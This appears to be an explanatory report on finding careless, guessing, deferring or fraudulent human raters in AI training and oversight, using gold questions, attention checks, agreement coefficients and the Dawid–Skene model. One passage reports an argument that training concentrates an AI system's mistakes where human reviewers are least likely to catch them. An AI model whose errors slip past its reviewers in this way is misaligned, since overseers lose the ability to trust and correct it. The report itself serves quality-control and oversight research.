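# Gold questions, attention checks and label aggregation for detecting unreliable human raters

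## Human raters as the source of answers in AI oversight, and how they go wrong

A rater is a person who judges items. Each item is a single question, such as which of two answers from an AI system is correct. AI developers use these judgements to train and check their systems. Some raters are careless, some guess, some copy and some make honest mistakes, and researchers have several techniques for telling them apart. A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed in with the real items to score the rater. An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it should answer correctly. Label aggregation combines several raters' answers to an item into one, and its statistical versions also estimate how reliable each rater is.

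Much of this comes from crowdsourcing, in which clients hand out small tasks over the internet to people they never meet. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) lists labelling images, translating and transcribing as typical jobs, and describes the crowd as people of unknown and very diverse abilities, skills and objectives. If two workers disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog, the client can look at the photograph, but many of the judgments AI developers now ask people to make are much harder to settle.

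### Where human judgements enter

A program can check a numerical answer, a formal proof or code that comes with tests, so developers train models on such tasks without human raters. Many other tasks, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, and a human has to verify the answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. Raters compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the language model to maximise the predicted reward. A bad judgement therefore affects training on prompts that no rater saw, because the reward model generalises from it.

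*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of possible replies. Across OpenAI's projects, the number of contractors can exceed ten thousand, according to an internal document that Cox obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work the company gives to crowd workers.

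People also review what an AI system does after training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user's click is a judgement, just as a contractor's rating is.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. In debate, one of these methods, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the verdict decides which system the training rewards. Such judges are often wrong, even after a debate. In the experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), on ten scientific and technological discoveries, human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it.

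Theorists call the person in such a scheme a human oracle, meaning that the method treats the person's judgement as the answer. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the oracle as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of possible questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over those answers. The output is a distribution because the same question can get different answers on different days. An oversight method breaks a question that is too big for anyone into smaller and smaller ones until it reaches questions a person can answer. It has nothing further to check those answers against, so it treats them as fact, and the proofs about the method hold only so far as the answers are good enough.

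### How raters fail

Irving's notation makes it easy to separate noise from systematic error. If a person's answers to a question vary but are right more often than wrong, asking again or asking more people averages out the noise. A systematic error is one that many raters make on the same items, so asking more of them does not remove it. By contrast, errors are independent if, once the true answer to an item is fixed, knowing about one rater's mistake does not help predict another's.

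It isn't always obvious which sort of error a careless, unskilled or dishonest rater produces. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a worker's expertise, effort and truthfulness (how likely the worker is to give the answer they believe). Most of the older failures fall under one of these three.

Raters can err because they don't make the effort to pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't measure how often users err, because most of the commands were probably harmless, and it comes from an announcement arguing for less manual review. But users who clicked "approve"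 every time would all make the same errors, because they would approve every harmful command. Inattention therefore causes random errors when careless answers vary, but systematic errors when the interface offers a natural default.

Guessing is closer to pure noise. One contractor told Cox that they paid "zero attention to the results" and either chose at random or picked the worst output on purpose. People also guess intermittently without meaning any harm, and Jin and colleagues note that they may have no other way to answer extremely difficult questions. Such raters can be excellent on some items and worthless on others, which makes them harder to spot than raters who always guess.

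Lack of skill is hard to screen for because clients often rely on workers to report their own skills. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people decide whether the word "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or singular. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who had not were right 69.0% of the time. Hartmann suspects that the recruiting platform never made clear that this category meant linguistics. Seven local students, recruited for their results in linguistics classes, reached 80.8%, but the group was so small that the gap is not statistically significant. Unskilled raters make random errors when they have no idea of the answer, and systematic errors when a wrong answer is more attractive than the right one.

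Deliberate fraud includes account renting, spam and sabotage. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp in verified accounts for AI-training platforms, so the person rating may not be the one who passed the identity check. Their answers may still be good; one person renting an account claimed experience in maths, chemistry and biology. Spam is worse. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports that, according to internal documents, contributors to a Scale AI programme that trained Google's systems in 2023 and 2024 submitted gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning. Scale AI disputes this and says it removed spam before anything reached customers. Gibberish adds random error, while saboteurs who reliably pick the worse answer add systematic error, though other raters outvote them unless there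 are many saboteurs.

The remaining failures have become more pressing with AI itself, and they lean heavily to the systematic side.

Some raters hand the task to an AI system. OpenAI forbids its contractors to do this, and Cox found several who had lost their jobs for it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen AI-written ones. It also cites estimates that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text. The rate may well be lower for simple comparisons, because choosing between A and B is less of a temptation to use a model than writing a paragraph. Workers who consult the same few models will share those models' mistakes, and nearly a third of the 44 researchers had noticed suspiciously similar answers from different people.

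A deferring rater submits the answer of the AI system being judged as their own without testing it, and can do so in good faith. *Confirmation Bias*, a study of scalable oversight, describes a strategy of answering when one knows and deferring to the model when one does not. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though the advice was usually wrong. With no money at stake, they answered more questions than people without the advice, got fewer right, and felt more confident. Paying for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests the problem was more one of willingness than ability. Deferring raters repeat the AI system's own errors, so their errors are highly systematic.

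Finally, a rater can be attentive, competent and honest, and still be misled. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists people's preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. Training makes this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the mistakes they do catch and leaves the rest.

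The client's instructions can also mislead raters. Hartmann's instructions told raters to label "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but also said that statements about all members of a group were generic, and many raters followed the second rule. Accepting "generic" on the three affected items raised the better raters' average from 78.5% to 79.7%. The effect is small, but adding raters with the same instructions would not have removed it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that working conditions shift raters' judgement as they go along, many of them in the same direction.

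When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This gives some indication of how much of the error in real preference data is systematic, because errors that cancelled out would have left those averages roughly where they were. Without an answer key, nobody could tell which set of verdicts was better.

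### Whether anyone has the answer

Ground truth is the correct answer to an item, established independently of the raters being assessed. It is not always available, and some techniques for finding bad raters depend on it much more than others.

Sometimes an answer key exists. Hartmann had one that covered every item, and could therefore score each person directly. But even this key came from human judgment. Hartmann labelled the comments and compared the labels with a linguist colleague's, and the two agreed closely but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

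In other cases, experts can supply an answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for oversight research, relies on experts to confirm where the errors are, and describes accurate labels for long reasoning as expensive and slow to produce. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) based an experimental design on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI systems of the time fail. Experimenters can use the specialists' answers to check how non-specialists perform without them.

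For some items, no one can produce an answer key. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the human oracle's error rate by experiment when, for many of the questions it would be asked, there are no true answers to compare with. Irving replied that more expertise and more time will sometimes produce better answers. That makes an answer key possible for some questions, but not for judging an argument that no available expert can follow. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI-written safety research will contain some arguments of this kind.

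Questions of taste have no single correct answer, which makes it hard to count errors in preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in one public dataset of human preferences and 47.8% in another. The higher figure would make the labels barely better than coin flips, but part of it is probably ordinary disagreement between people who want different things.

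### A worked example

Suppose every item has two options, A and B, each correct half the time. An AI system proposes an answer to each item and is right 75% of the time. Three types of rater judge the items. The careful rater is right 85% of the time and makes errors independent of the other raters' and the AI system's. The coin-flipper is right 50% of the time. The deferring rater copies the AI system, so is also right 75% of the time.

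A confusion matrix is a table giving, for each true answer, how often a rater gives each possible answer. Assuming that neither the raters nor the AI system do better on one letter than on the other, the matrices are these:

| True answer | Careful rater answers A / B | Coin-flipper answers A / B | Deferring rater answers A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% / 15% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 25% |
| B | 15% / 85% | 50% / 50% | 25% / 75% |

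The matrix gives more information than a single accuracy score. A rater who always answered A would also be right half the time, but both rows of their matrix would show 100% and 0%. A saboteur's matrix would look like the careful rater's with the columns swapped. A rater who is careful on half the items and flips a coin on the rest has 67.5% on the diagonal, the same as a mediocre rater who tries hard on all of them.

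Majority vote, the simplest form of label aggregation, takes the answer that most raters gave. Jin and colleagues note that it treats all responses as independent and equally good, and that it needs most of the crowd to be reliable and enough answers per item. When those conditions hold it does well. Three careful raters reach the right verdict if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

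If three people are each wrong on 15% of items and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on about 6%. In Hartmann's study, 48 raters were individually right on roughly 70% of items on average, and their majority vote was right on 86.2%.

Other panels of three do less well:

| Panel | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|
| Three careful raters | 94% |
| Two careful raters and a coin-flipper | 85% |
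| Three coin-flippers | 50% |
| Three deferring raters | 75% |
| One careful rater and two deferring raters | 75% |

One coin-flipper removes the whole gain from voting, leaving the panel no better than one careful rater. Three deferring raters stay at 75%, and thirty would too, because they all give the AI system's answer. Their confusion matrices don't show this, because each matrix describes one rater and doesn't record which raters err together. Three raters with the same matrices but independent errors would reach 84% by voting. On the mixed panel in the last row, the careful rater may well notice when the AI system is wrong, but is always outvoted two to one.

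## The case for testing raters on questions with known answers

The simplest way to find out whether a rater is any good is to ask them questions the client already knows the answers to. This needs no statistical model, works even with a single rater and, most importantly, needs no assumptions about how other raters behave. The three deferring raters in the worked example agree on every item, so a client who checked only agreement would think they were an excellent panel, but one with an answer key would see their shared mistakes.

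Most organisations that buy or sell human judgements in bulk take this view. Appen and Toloka, which run crowdsourcing platforms, have built gold questions into their software. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, advises all researchers to add their own checks. Attention checks are also common in psychology. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) found that 42% of the 139 articles one leading journal published in 2019 used them to exclude people. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists known-answer tasks among the standard ways to estimate the quality of preference data for AI training.

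*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate machine-written text, found that only 6% of papers reported filtering their data with attention checks or similar steps, and 22% reported any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings. Supporters of testing can fairly argue that much of the bad data comes from projects that never tested their raters.

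### How gold questions work

The "known" answer to a test question is only the answer of someone the client trusts more than the average rater. In its guide to test questions, Appen tells clients to pick items from their own data and write down the correct answer to each, along with the reason for it. Toloka offers to do this for clients. According to its *Improve data labeling quality with automated control tasks*, Toloka's software picks suitable items from the client's pool and experienced workers label them.

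Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job, which raters should be unable to tell apart from the real items. If the options are yes and no, each should be correct about equally often. Otherwise a rater could do well by always giving the more common answer. When an item is partly subjective, the client can accept more than one answer. For example, both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" can count as correct for a tweet that falls between them.

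Clients can use gold questions before the work starts, during it, or both. In Appen's "quiz mode", every question is a gold question, and a rater has to pass before seeing any real items. Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that people who fail are not paid and can never work on that job again. In "work mode", raters see pages of five to ten items, one of which is a gold question. A quiz is cheap for the client and keeps out raters who can't do the task, but it only measures how people behave when they know they are being tested. Gold questions hidden in the work can also expose a rater who passes the quiz and then stops trying or rents the account to someone else.

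When a rater misses a gold question, Appen's software normally shows them the correct answer and the reason for it, so the test also serves as training. But raters can then pass the answers on to each other. Clients who worry about this can hide the answers, but then raters don't learn from their mistakes. Because raters learn the answers, each rater sees a given gold question only once. By default, a rater who has seen all the gold questions can do no more work on that job, so a client who writes too few runs out of raters.

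Finally, the client sets a threshold for removal. In the strict version described in Appen's *Quality Management*, the platform removes any rater whose accuracy falls below the minimum at any point, discards all their answers and collects replacements from other people. On Toloka, a banned rater's earlier answers still count unless the client rejects them or sets up a rule to collect them again. This default is surprising, because a client who bans someone for bad answers presumably doesn't want to keep those answers.

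Raters on Appen can also contest a test question they think is unfair. If the client corrects the key or withdraws the question, the software updates the scores of everyone who got it wrong, and raters it had removed can come back. If too many people miss or contest the questions, the job pauses automatically. These features matter because a wrong key penalises the raters who answered correctly, which does more harm than a rater's mistake.

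Gold questions require items with right answers. Toloka, which calls them control tasks, advises clients not to use them to ask about preferences. That seems to rule them out for much of the data used in RLHF. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, got round this by making up items in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asks for a school science essay, and the responses are an essay, a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise, people will choose the essay whatever their taste in essays. However, an item like this only tests whether the rater has read it, so it is an attention check.

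### Kinds of attention check

The most direct kind of check tells people which answer to give. Lundmark and colleagues present an example that asks respondents to select "Slightly disagree", supposedly to test whether their computer is working properly. Rating tasks can use the same kind of check. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), people labelled online posts in bundles of 30, and three posts in each bundle came with an instruction to choose a particular label. The researchers dropped a person's labels for the bundle if that person failed two of the three checks.

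A second kind of check hides the instruction. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, showed people what looked like an ordinary question about which sports they play, but the text above it told them to ignore the question and click on the title instead. Anyone who skipped the text and ticked some sports failed the check.

In an early version of this check, given on paper, 28.7% of students with no particular interest in psychology failed, compared with 17.5% of students who were thinking of studying it and 14.0% of uninterested students with a supervisor in the room. This is roughly what one would expect if the check measures effort.

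Oppenheimer and colleagues then tested whether the check improved their data. They asked 213 people how much they would pay for a can of soda from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort. The two versions differed by only a few words, and earlier research had found that people offer more at the resort. The full sample showed no such effect. But 46% of the participants had failed the check, and those who passed offered $3.04 on average at the resort and $2.05 at the store. The answers of those who failed were all over the place. (The difference in effect between the two groups was not itself statistically significant, which the researchers put down to this scatter.)

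In a second study, 35% of participants failed the check at first, and the software made them try again until they passed. They then gave much the same answers as everyone else. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore recommend putting the check early and using it to get people to pay attention, so the client doesn't have to throw away their data.

Other checks present an impossible claim. A well-known example is "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", but Curran and Hauser (2019) found that people occasionally have a valid reason for the "wrong" answer. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* suggests a statement about swimming across the Atlantic to get to work every day. Prolific counts any degree of disagreement as a pass and doesn't allow a neutral option.

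A manipulation check is a question about the content of the study. In one of Lundmark and colleagues' examples, participants read about a referral bonus for an email service and then had to say whether they or a friend had sent the invitations. A client whose raters compare two AI answers to a medical question could similarly ask them which answer recommended seeing a doctor. This is closer to the real task than the other checks, since a rater who can't say what the answers contained can hardly have compared them.

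The last kind, the seriousness check, asks people whether the researchers should use their data and promises full payment either way. It works only if people who answered carelessly admit it.

Prolific restricts how researchers can use attention checks. In studies of five minutes or longer, researchers can reject a participant's work only if the participant fails at least two checks. The checks can't rely on memory, small print or prior knowledge, and they should test attention to the question more than to the instructions above it. These rules give researchers few ways to use hidden checks.

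An attention check doesn't measure ability. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gave trial tasks to people who wanted to label TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The study excluded one candidate who got two of three attention checks right, below the 80% threshold. It also excluded a candidate who passed the checks but whose answers on whether comments were negative barely agreed with anyone else's (the average kappa was only 0.13).

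### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose the client in the earlier worked example asks each rater ten gold questions and requires eight correct answers. The careful rater, at 85% accuracy, passes with eight, nine or ten right, and the chances of these add up as follows:

45 × 0.85⁸ × 0.15² + 10 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15 + 0.85¹⁰ = 0.276 + 0.347 + 0.197 ≈ 0.82

The 45 counts the ways to choose which two of the ten questions the rater gets wrong, and the 10 counts the ways to choose one. Even a careful rater fails 18% of the time through bad luck. The coin-flipper passes 5.5% of the time and the deferring rater 53%. A careful rater who guesses on a fifth of the items gets 78% of them right on average and passes 62% of the time.

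Longer tests with the same 80% pass mark do better:

| Gold questions | Needed to pass | Careful rater passes | Careful, guesses on a fifth | Deferring rater passes | Coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 82% | 62% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 83% | 54% | 41% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 40 | 88% | 44% | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 80 | 93% | 37% | 15% | under 0.01% |

Ten gold questions are enough to catch raters who always guess, but far too few to distinguish a careful rater from one who is usually careful but sometimes guesses. Even a hundred gold questions fail to detect more than a third of the raters who sometimes guess.

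Attention checks are even weaker here because there are usually so few of them. A rater whose mind wanders on a fifth of the items will fail two out of three checks at most 10% of the time. This may partly explain why checks sometimes catch hardly anyone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) mixed three attention checks into the work of 424 fact checkers and excluded four. The fact checkers may just as well have been good, since Prolific had already screened the pool they came from.

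*Cultivating Pluralism* had a similar problem with the number of tests. In its training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and people who failed two were removed. But the phase required only ten tasks from each person, or about one test each. If most people did only the required ten, few could have failed twice. The team removed more than 350 people over the whole project, but it also had auditors read people's written reasons for their choices.

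The deferring rater has a 53% chance of passing if the AI system is right on 75% of the gold questions, as it is on the real items. But the client can choose gold questions so that the system gets at least three of the ten wrong. A rater who always copies it will then score at most seven and fail. The careful rater's chances stay the same, as long as their errors are independent of the AI system's. This costs much less than a longer test, but the client has to know where the AI system goes wrong.

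Raising the pass mark is another option, but it also fails more careful raters. If the client demands nine out of ten, the deferring rater's chance of passing drops to 24%, but the careful rater's drops to 54%. *CounterCount* (2026), which needed people to count things in pictures, considered requiring a perfect score on eight trial questions, but calculated that this would wrongly reject about a fifth of excellent annotators for a single slip. Annotators who are right 97% of the time would fail about that often, since 0.97⁸ is 0.78. The paper settled on 87.5%, or seven out of eight. Each question had four options, so a pure guesser would pass less than once in 2,000 attempts. With two options, a guesser would pass about once in 28.

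The test's results also depend on how many raters are bad to begin with. In a 2012 survey study, Meade et al. classed about 10–12% of undergraduates as careless. If 90 careful raters and ten coin-flippers take the ten-question test, it removes on average between nine and ten of the coin-flippers, but also 16 of the careful raters. The client benefits, because over 99% of the remaining raters are careful. But most of the people who failed were careful too, and if the platform doesn't pay for quizzes and permanently bans those who fail, they lose both the time they spent and any future work there.

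A threshold excludes more careful raters when the platform applies it continuously. One example in Toloka's documentation bars anyone who gets less than 75% right over their last ten control tasks, so raters need at least eight right. The careful rater has an 82% chance of meeting that threshold on any one set of ten. The chance of meeting it on five separate sets in a row is 0.82⁵, or 37%, and it is lower if the software recalculates the score after every answer. A client who wants to keep careful raters for months needs a lower threshold than one who tests them once.

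### How many gold questions are enough

Every gold question costs as much as a real one and produces no new data. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, people took about three minutes per item and earned £15 an hour. At that rate, a 50-question test would take two and a half hours and cost about £37 per person. The average participant answered only 18 items in total. Judging a rater takes even longer if the gold questions are hidden among real ones. With one gold question per page of ten, a rater will have answered 450 real items by the fiftieth gold question.

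Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out the best balance for a slightly different use of gold questions. In their set-up the client doesn't remove anyone, but uses the gold questions to correct each worker's answers. Workers estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker has a fixed bias, meaning that they tend to guess too high or too low by a certain amount, and there is random noise on top. Each worker answers ℓ items, of which k are gold questions. The client averages the worker's errors on the gold questions to estimate the bias, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and then averages the corrected answers of the r workers who saw each real item. The expected squared error is

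(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first part is the error that would remain if the client knew every worker's bias exactly. The 1/k is the penalty for having to estimate the bias from only k questions. More gold questions shrink the penalty, but they also leave fewer answers for the real items, so r falls in proportion to ℓ − k. The best compromise is a k of about √ℓ.

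For a worker who answers 100 items, the formula gives nine gold questions. Using only one, or as many as fifty, would increase the squared error by about two-thirds, but anything from five to twenty is within 8% of the best result. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, and the client has to estimate that too, the best number rises to about 15.

Appen's rate of one gold question per page of five to ten items comes to 10–20 per hundred. By the square-root rule, that is about right for a worker who answers a hundred items. For a worker who answers a thousand, the rule suggests about 31 gold questions, while Appen's rate would give 100 to 200. But Liu and colleagues assume that a worker's bias never changes, so a platform that wants to catch people who start well and then get lazy has to keep testing.

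The rule held up fairly well on real data. When 386 people predicted the results of American football games, the best number of gold questions was close to the number the theory predicted. When 155 students guessed the prices of household goods, the best number was somewhat higher than predicted, but following the theory would have reduced accuracy only slightly. The result is about continuous quantities, so it is only a rule of thumb for choices between A and B.

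The price data also provide one of the best arguments for gold questions. The students all tended to guess too low, so comparing their answers with each other would not have revealed the error. A few items with known prices reveal it immediately. Liu and colleagues found that a client can manage with far fewer gold questions by using a statistical model that also learns about the workers from the real items. But when they deliberately gave such a model data that broke its assumptions, it needed almost half of the budget for gold questions and still did worse than scoring the workers on the gold questions alone.

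### Allowing for difficulty

A fixed pass mark treats all gold questions as equally hard, which is unfair to raters who draw the difficult ones. It also rejects many honest raters of modest ability. A rater who is right 70% of the time, like the typical crowdworker in Hartmann's study, has a 38% chance of passing a test that requires eight correct answers out of ten. Such a test would have rejected most of that group, even though the group's majority vote did well.

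The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by giving each rater an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If the rater's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If the ability is three units higher, the chance is 95%. With two options, a rater who guesses is right half the time, so for very hard questions the client needs a version of the model in which the chance never falls below 50%. Once the client knows the difficulties, they can compare raters who answered different questions. For example, seven out of ten on a hard set may indicate more ability than eight out of ten on an easy one.

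If everyone answers the same questions, this adjustment alone doesn't change the ranking of raters, because the Rasch model's estimate of ability depends only on the total score. In that case, it helps to look at which questions a rater missed. Suppose five of the ten gold questions are easy and five are hard. An honest rater of modest skill has a 95% chance of getting each easy question right and a 50% chance on each hard one. This rater gets eight or more right only 43% of the time, so they usually fail the fixed pass mark.

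Suppose two raters both scored seven, one with all five easy questions and two hard ones right, the other with two easy questions and all five hard ones right. The coin-flipper is equally likely to produce either pattern. The honest rater is about 25 times as likely as the coin-flipper to produce the first pattern, but the coin-flipper is about 280 times as likely as the honest rater to produce the second. A client using the pass mark would reject both raters, but one who took difficulty into account would keep the first.

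A crude version needs no model. It requires a perfect score on the easy questions and ignores the rest. In this example it keeps 77% of the honest low-skilled raters and lets in only 3% of the coin-flippers, so it beats the eight-out-of-ten rule on both counts. It doesn't catch saboteurs who answer the easy questions correctly, and it would pass most raters who defer to the AI system if the system also tends to get those questions right.

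In practice, estimates of a gold question's difficulty usually come from how often earlier raters missed it, which Appen's software reports. This gives up some of the independence from other raters that makes gold questions attractive. If nearly everyone misses a question, it may be very hard or its answer key may be wrong, and the client can't tell which from the number of misses alone.

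## The case for inferring reliability from agreement among raters

Gold questions cost money and produce no new data, and for some items nobody can write an answer key. A client who collects several answers to each item can instead compare the raters with each other. Careful raters tend to give the same answer because they are responding to the same facts, while raters who guess match others only by chance. Supporters of this view conclude that the client can work out both who is reliable and which answers are right from the raters' answers alone, without an answer key.

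Checking agreement among raters lets a client use more of each rater's answers as evidence of reliability. If one item in ten is a gold question, the gold questions test only a tenth of a rater's answers, while agreement can also test the rest if other people have answered the same items. Agreement also requires no answer key that could leak. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, point out that leaks force clients to keep changing their gold questions. Raters also can't save their effort for the test items, since there aren't any.

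Comparing raters requires several answers per item, and three raters cost three times as much as one. Gold questions are much cheaper for a client who would otherwise buy a single answer per item. But many clients already pay for several answers because they don't trust any one rater, and they can compare those answers to judge reliability at no extra cost.

The argument does assume that raters' errors are independent. Deferring raters agree perfectly while sharing every mistake.

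### Agreement coefficients

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Two careful raters from the worked example agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

But two coin-flippers would agree on half the items, so 74.5% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

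κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each answered at random in their usual proportions. Each careful rater answers A half the time and B half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.745 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.49.

| Pair of raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
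| Careful and careful | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Careful and deferring | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| Careful and coin-flipper | 50% | 0 |
| Deferring and deferring | 100% | 1 |

Without knowing a single answer, a client could use the first three rows to pick out the coin-flipper.

Kappa can be much lower than the raters' accuracy. When the answers are balanced and two raters have the same accuracy p, kappa equals (2p − 1)². Two raters who are right 70% of the time have a kappa of only 0.16, and a kappa of 0.8, which many researchers aim for, requires an accuracy of about 95%.

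Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and missing answers. In its basic form, it uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled answers. Suppose one rater answers A 90% of the time and another 50%. Chance agreement is 50% for kappa, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For alpha it is 58%, because the pooled share of A is 70% and 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Alpha is therefore lower than kappa when raters differ in how often they give each answer.

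The two coefficients are still the standard check on human coders in much of social science. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding AI-produced labels to the same standard, with different models, prompts and repeated runs in place of different people.

Both coefficients can fall when one answer is very common, even if the raters are as accurate as before. Suppose the two careful raters judge whether an AI system's replies are harmless, and 95% of the replies are. The raters are still right 85% of the time on both harmless and harmful replies, so they still agree on 74.5% of items. But each now answers "harmless" 81.5% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 69.8% and lowers kappa from 0.49 to 0.15.

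Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give a more extreme example, in which two raters with 90% accuracy have a kappa of −0.053 when 95% of items belong to one category. That figure is too low because it treats 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. Raters with independent errors would agree on 82% of the items, and their kappa would be about 0.25. If the two categories were equally common, it would be 0.64, so the paper is still right that accurate raters can have a low kappa when one category dominates.

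The low kappa is a reasonable warning that "harmful" labels in the harmlessness example are weak evidence. When one of the careful raters marks a reply as harmful, it is harmful only 23% of the time, because harmless replies are so common that the rater's mistakes on them outnumber the harmful replies they correctly flag. But a client who used kappa to judge the raters would get rid of two good ones.

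### What a model adds

Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. The harmlessness example shows why it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient because shared wrong answers count as much as shared right ones. Two saboteurs who always give the wrong answer to a two-option question have a perfect kappa. Hard items can also lead raters to make the same mistakes, though the effect is milder. In one collection of texts that one of the two researchers had helped to label, annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, which raised agreement.

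An agreement coefficient also describes a pair or group of raters, while the client wants to know about individual raters and items. If two raters disagree on a quarter of the items, kappa doesn't show which of them is wrong more often or which answers to keep. Researchers often measure agreement on a sample and, if it is high enough, have only one annotator label each remaining item. Passonneau and Carpenter note that few people check whether the sample resembles the rest.

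Small samples also make estimates of a rater's reliability less precise. If a rater gets 80 out of 100 gold questions right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. Intervals for agreement are even wider, and researchers rarely report them.

Passonneau and Carpenter's alternative is a statistical model in which each rater has their own error rates and each item has an unknown true answer. They tested it on choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, a task on which trained annotators had often disagreed. For 45 such words, they collected new labels from crowdworkers, up to 25 per sentence, and fitted the model. It assigned most sentences a sense with high certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones. However, the model itself estimates this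 certainty, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The model they used comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which dealt with patient records long before crowdsourcing existed. Several clinicians take a history from the same patient, their notes differ, and nobody knows the patient's true response. Using the most senior clinician's notes as the answer key would count each of that clinician's mistakes against the juniors who had got it right.

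The Dawid–Skene model describes how the answers come about. Each item has a true answer k, and the share of items with that answer is πₖ. Rater j has a confusion matrix θⱼ, where θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the rater answers l when the truth is k. Once the true answer is fixed, the raters answer independently. If yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer to item i, the probability of all the answers to that item is

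P(answers to item i) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The formula takes a product over raters because the model assumes independence, and it sums over k because the true answer is unknown. Multiplying this probability over all items gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. Fitting the model means finding the shares and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

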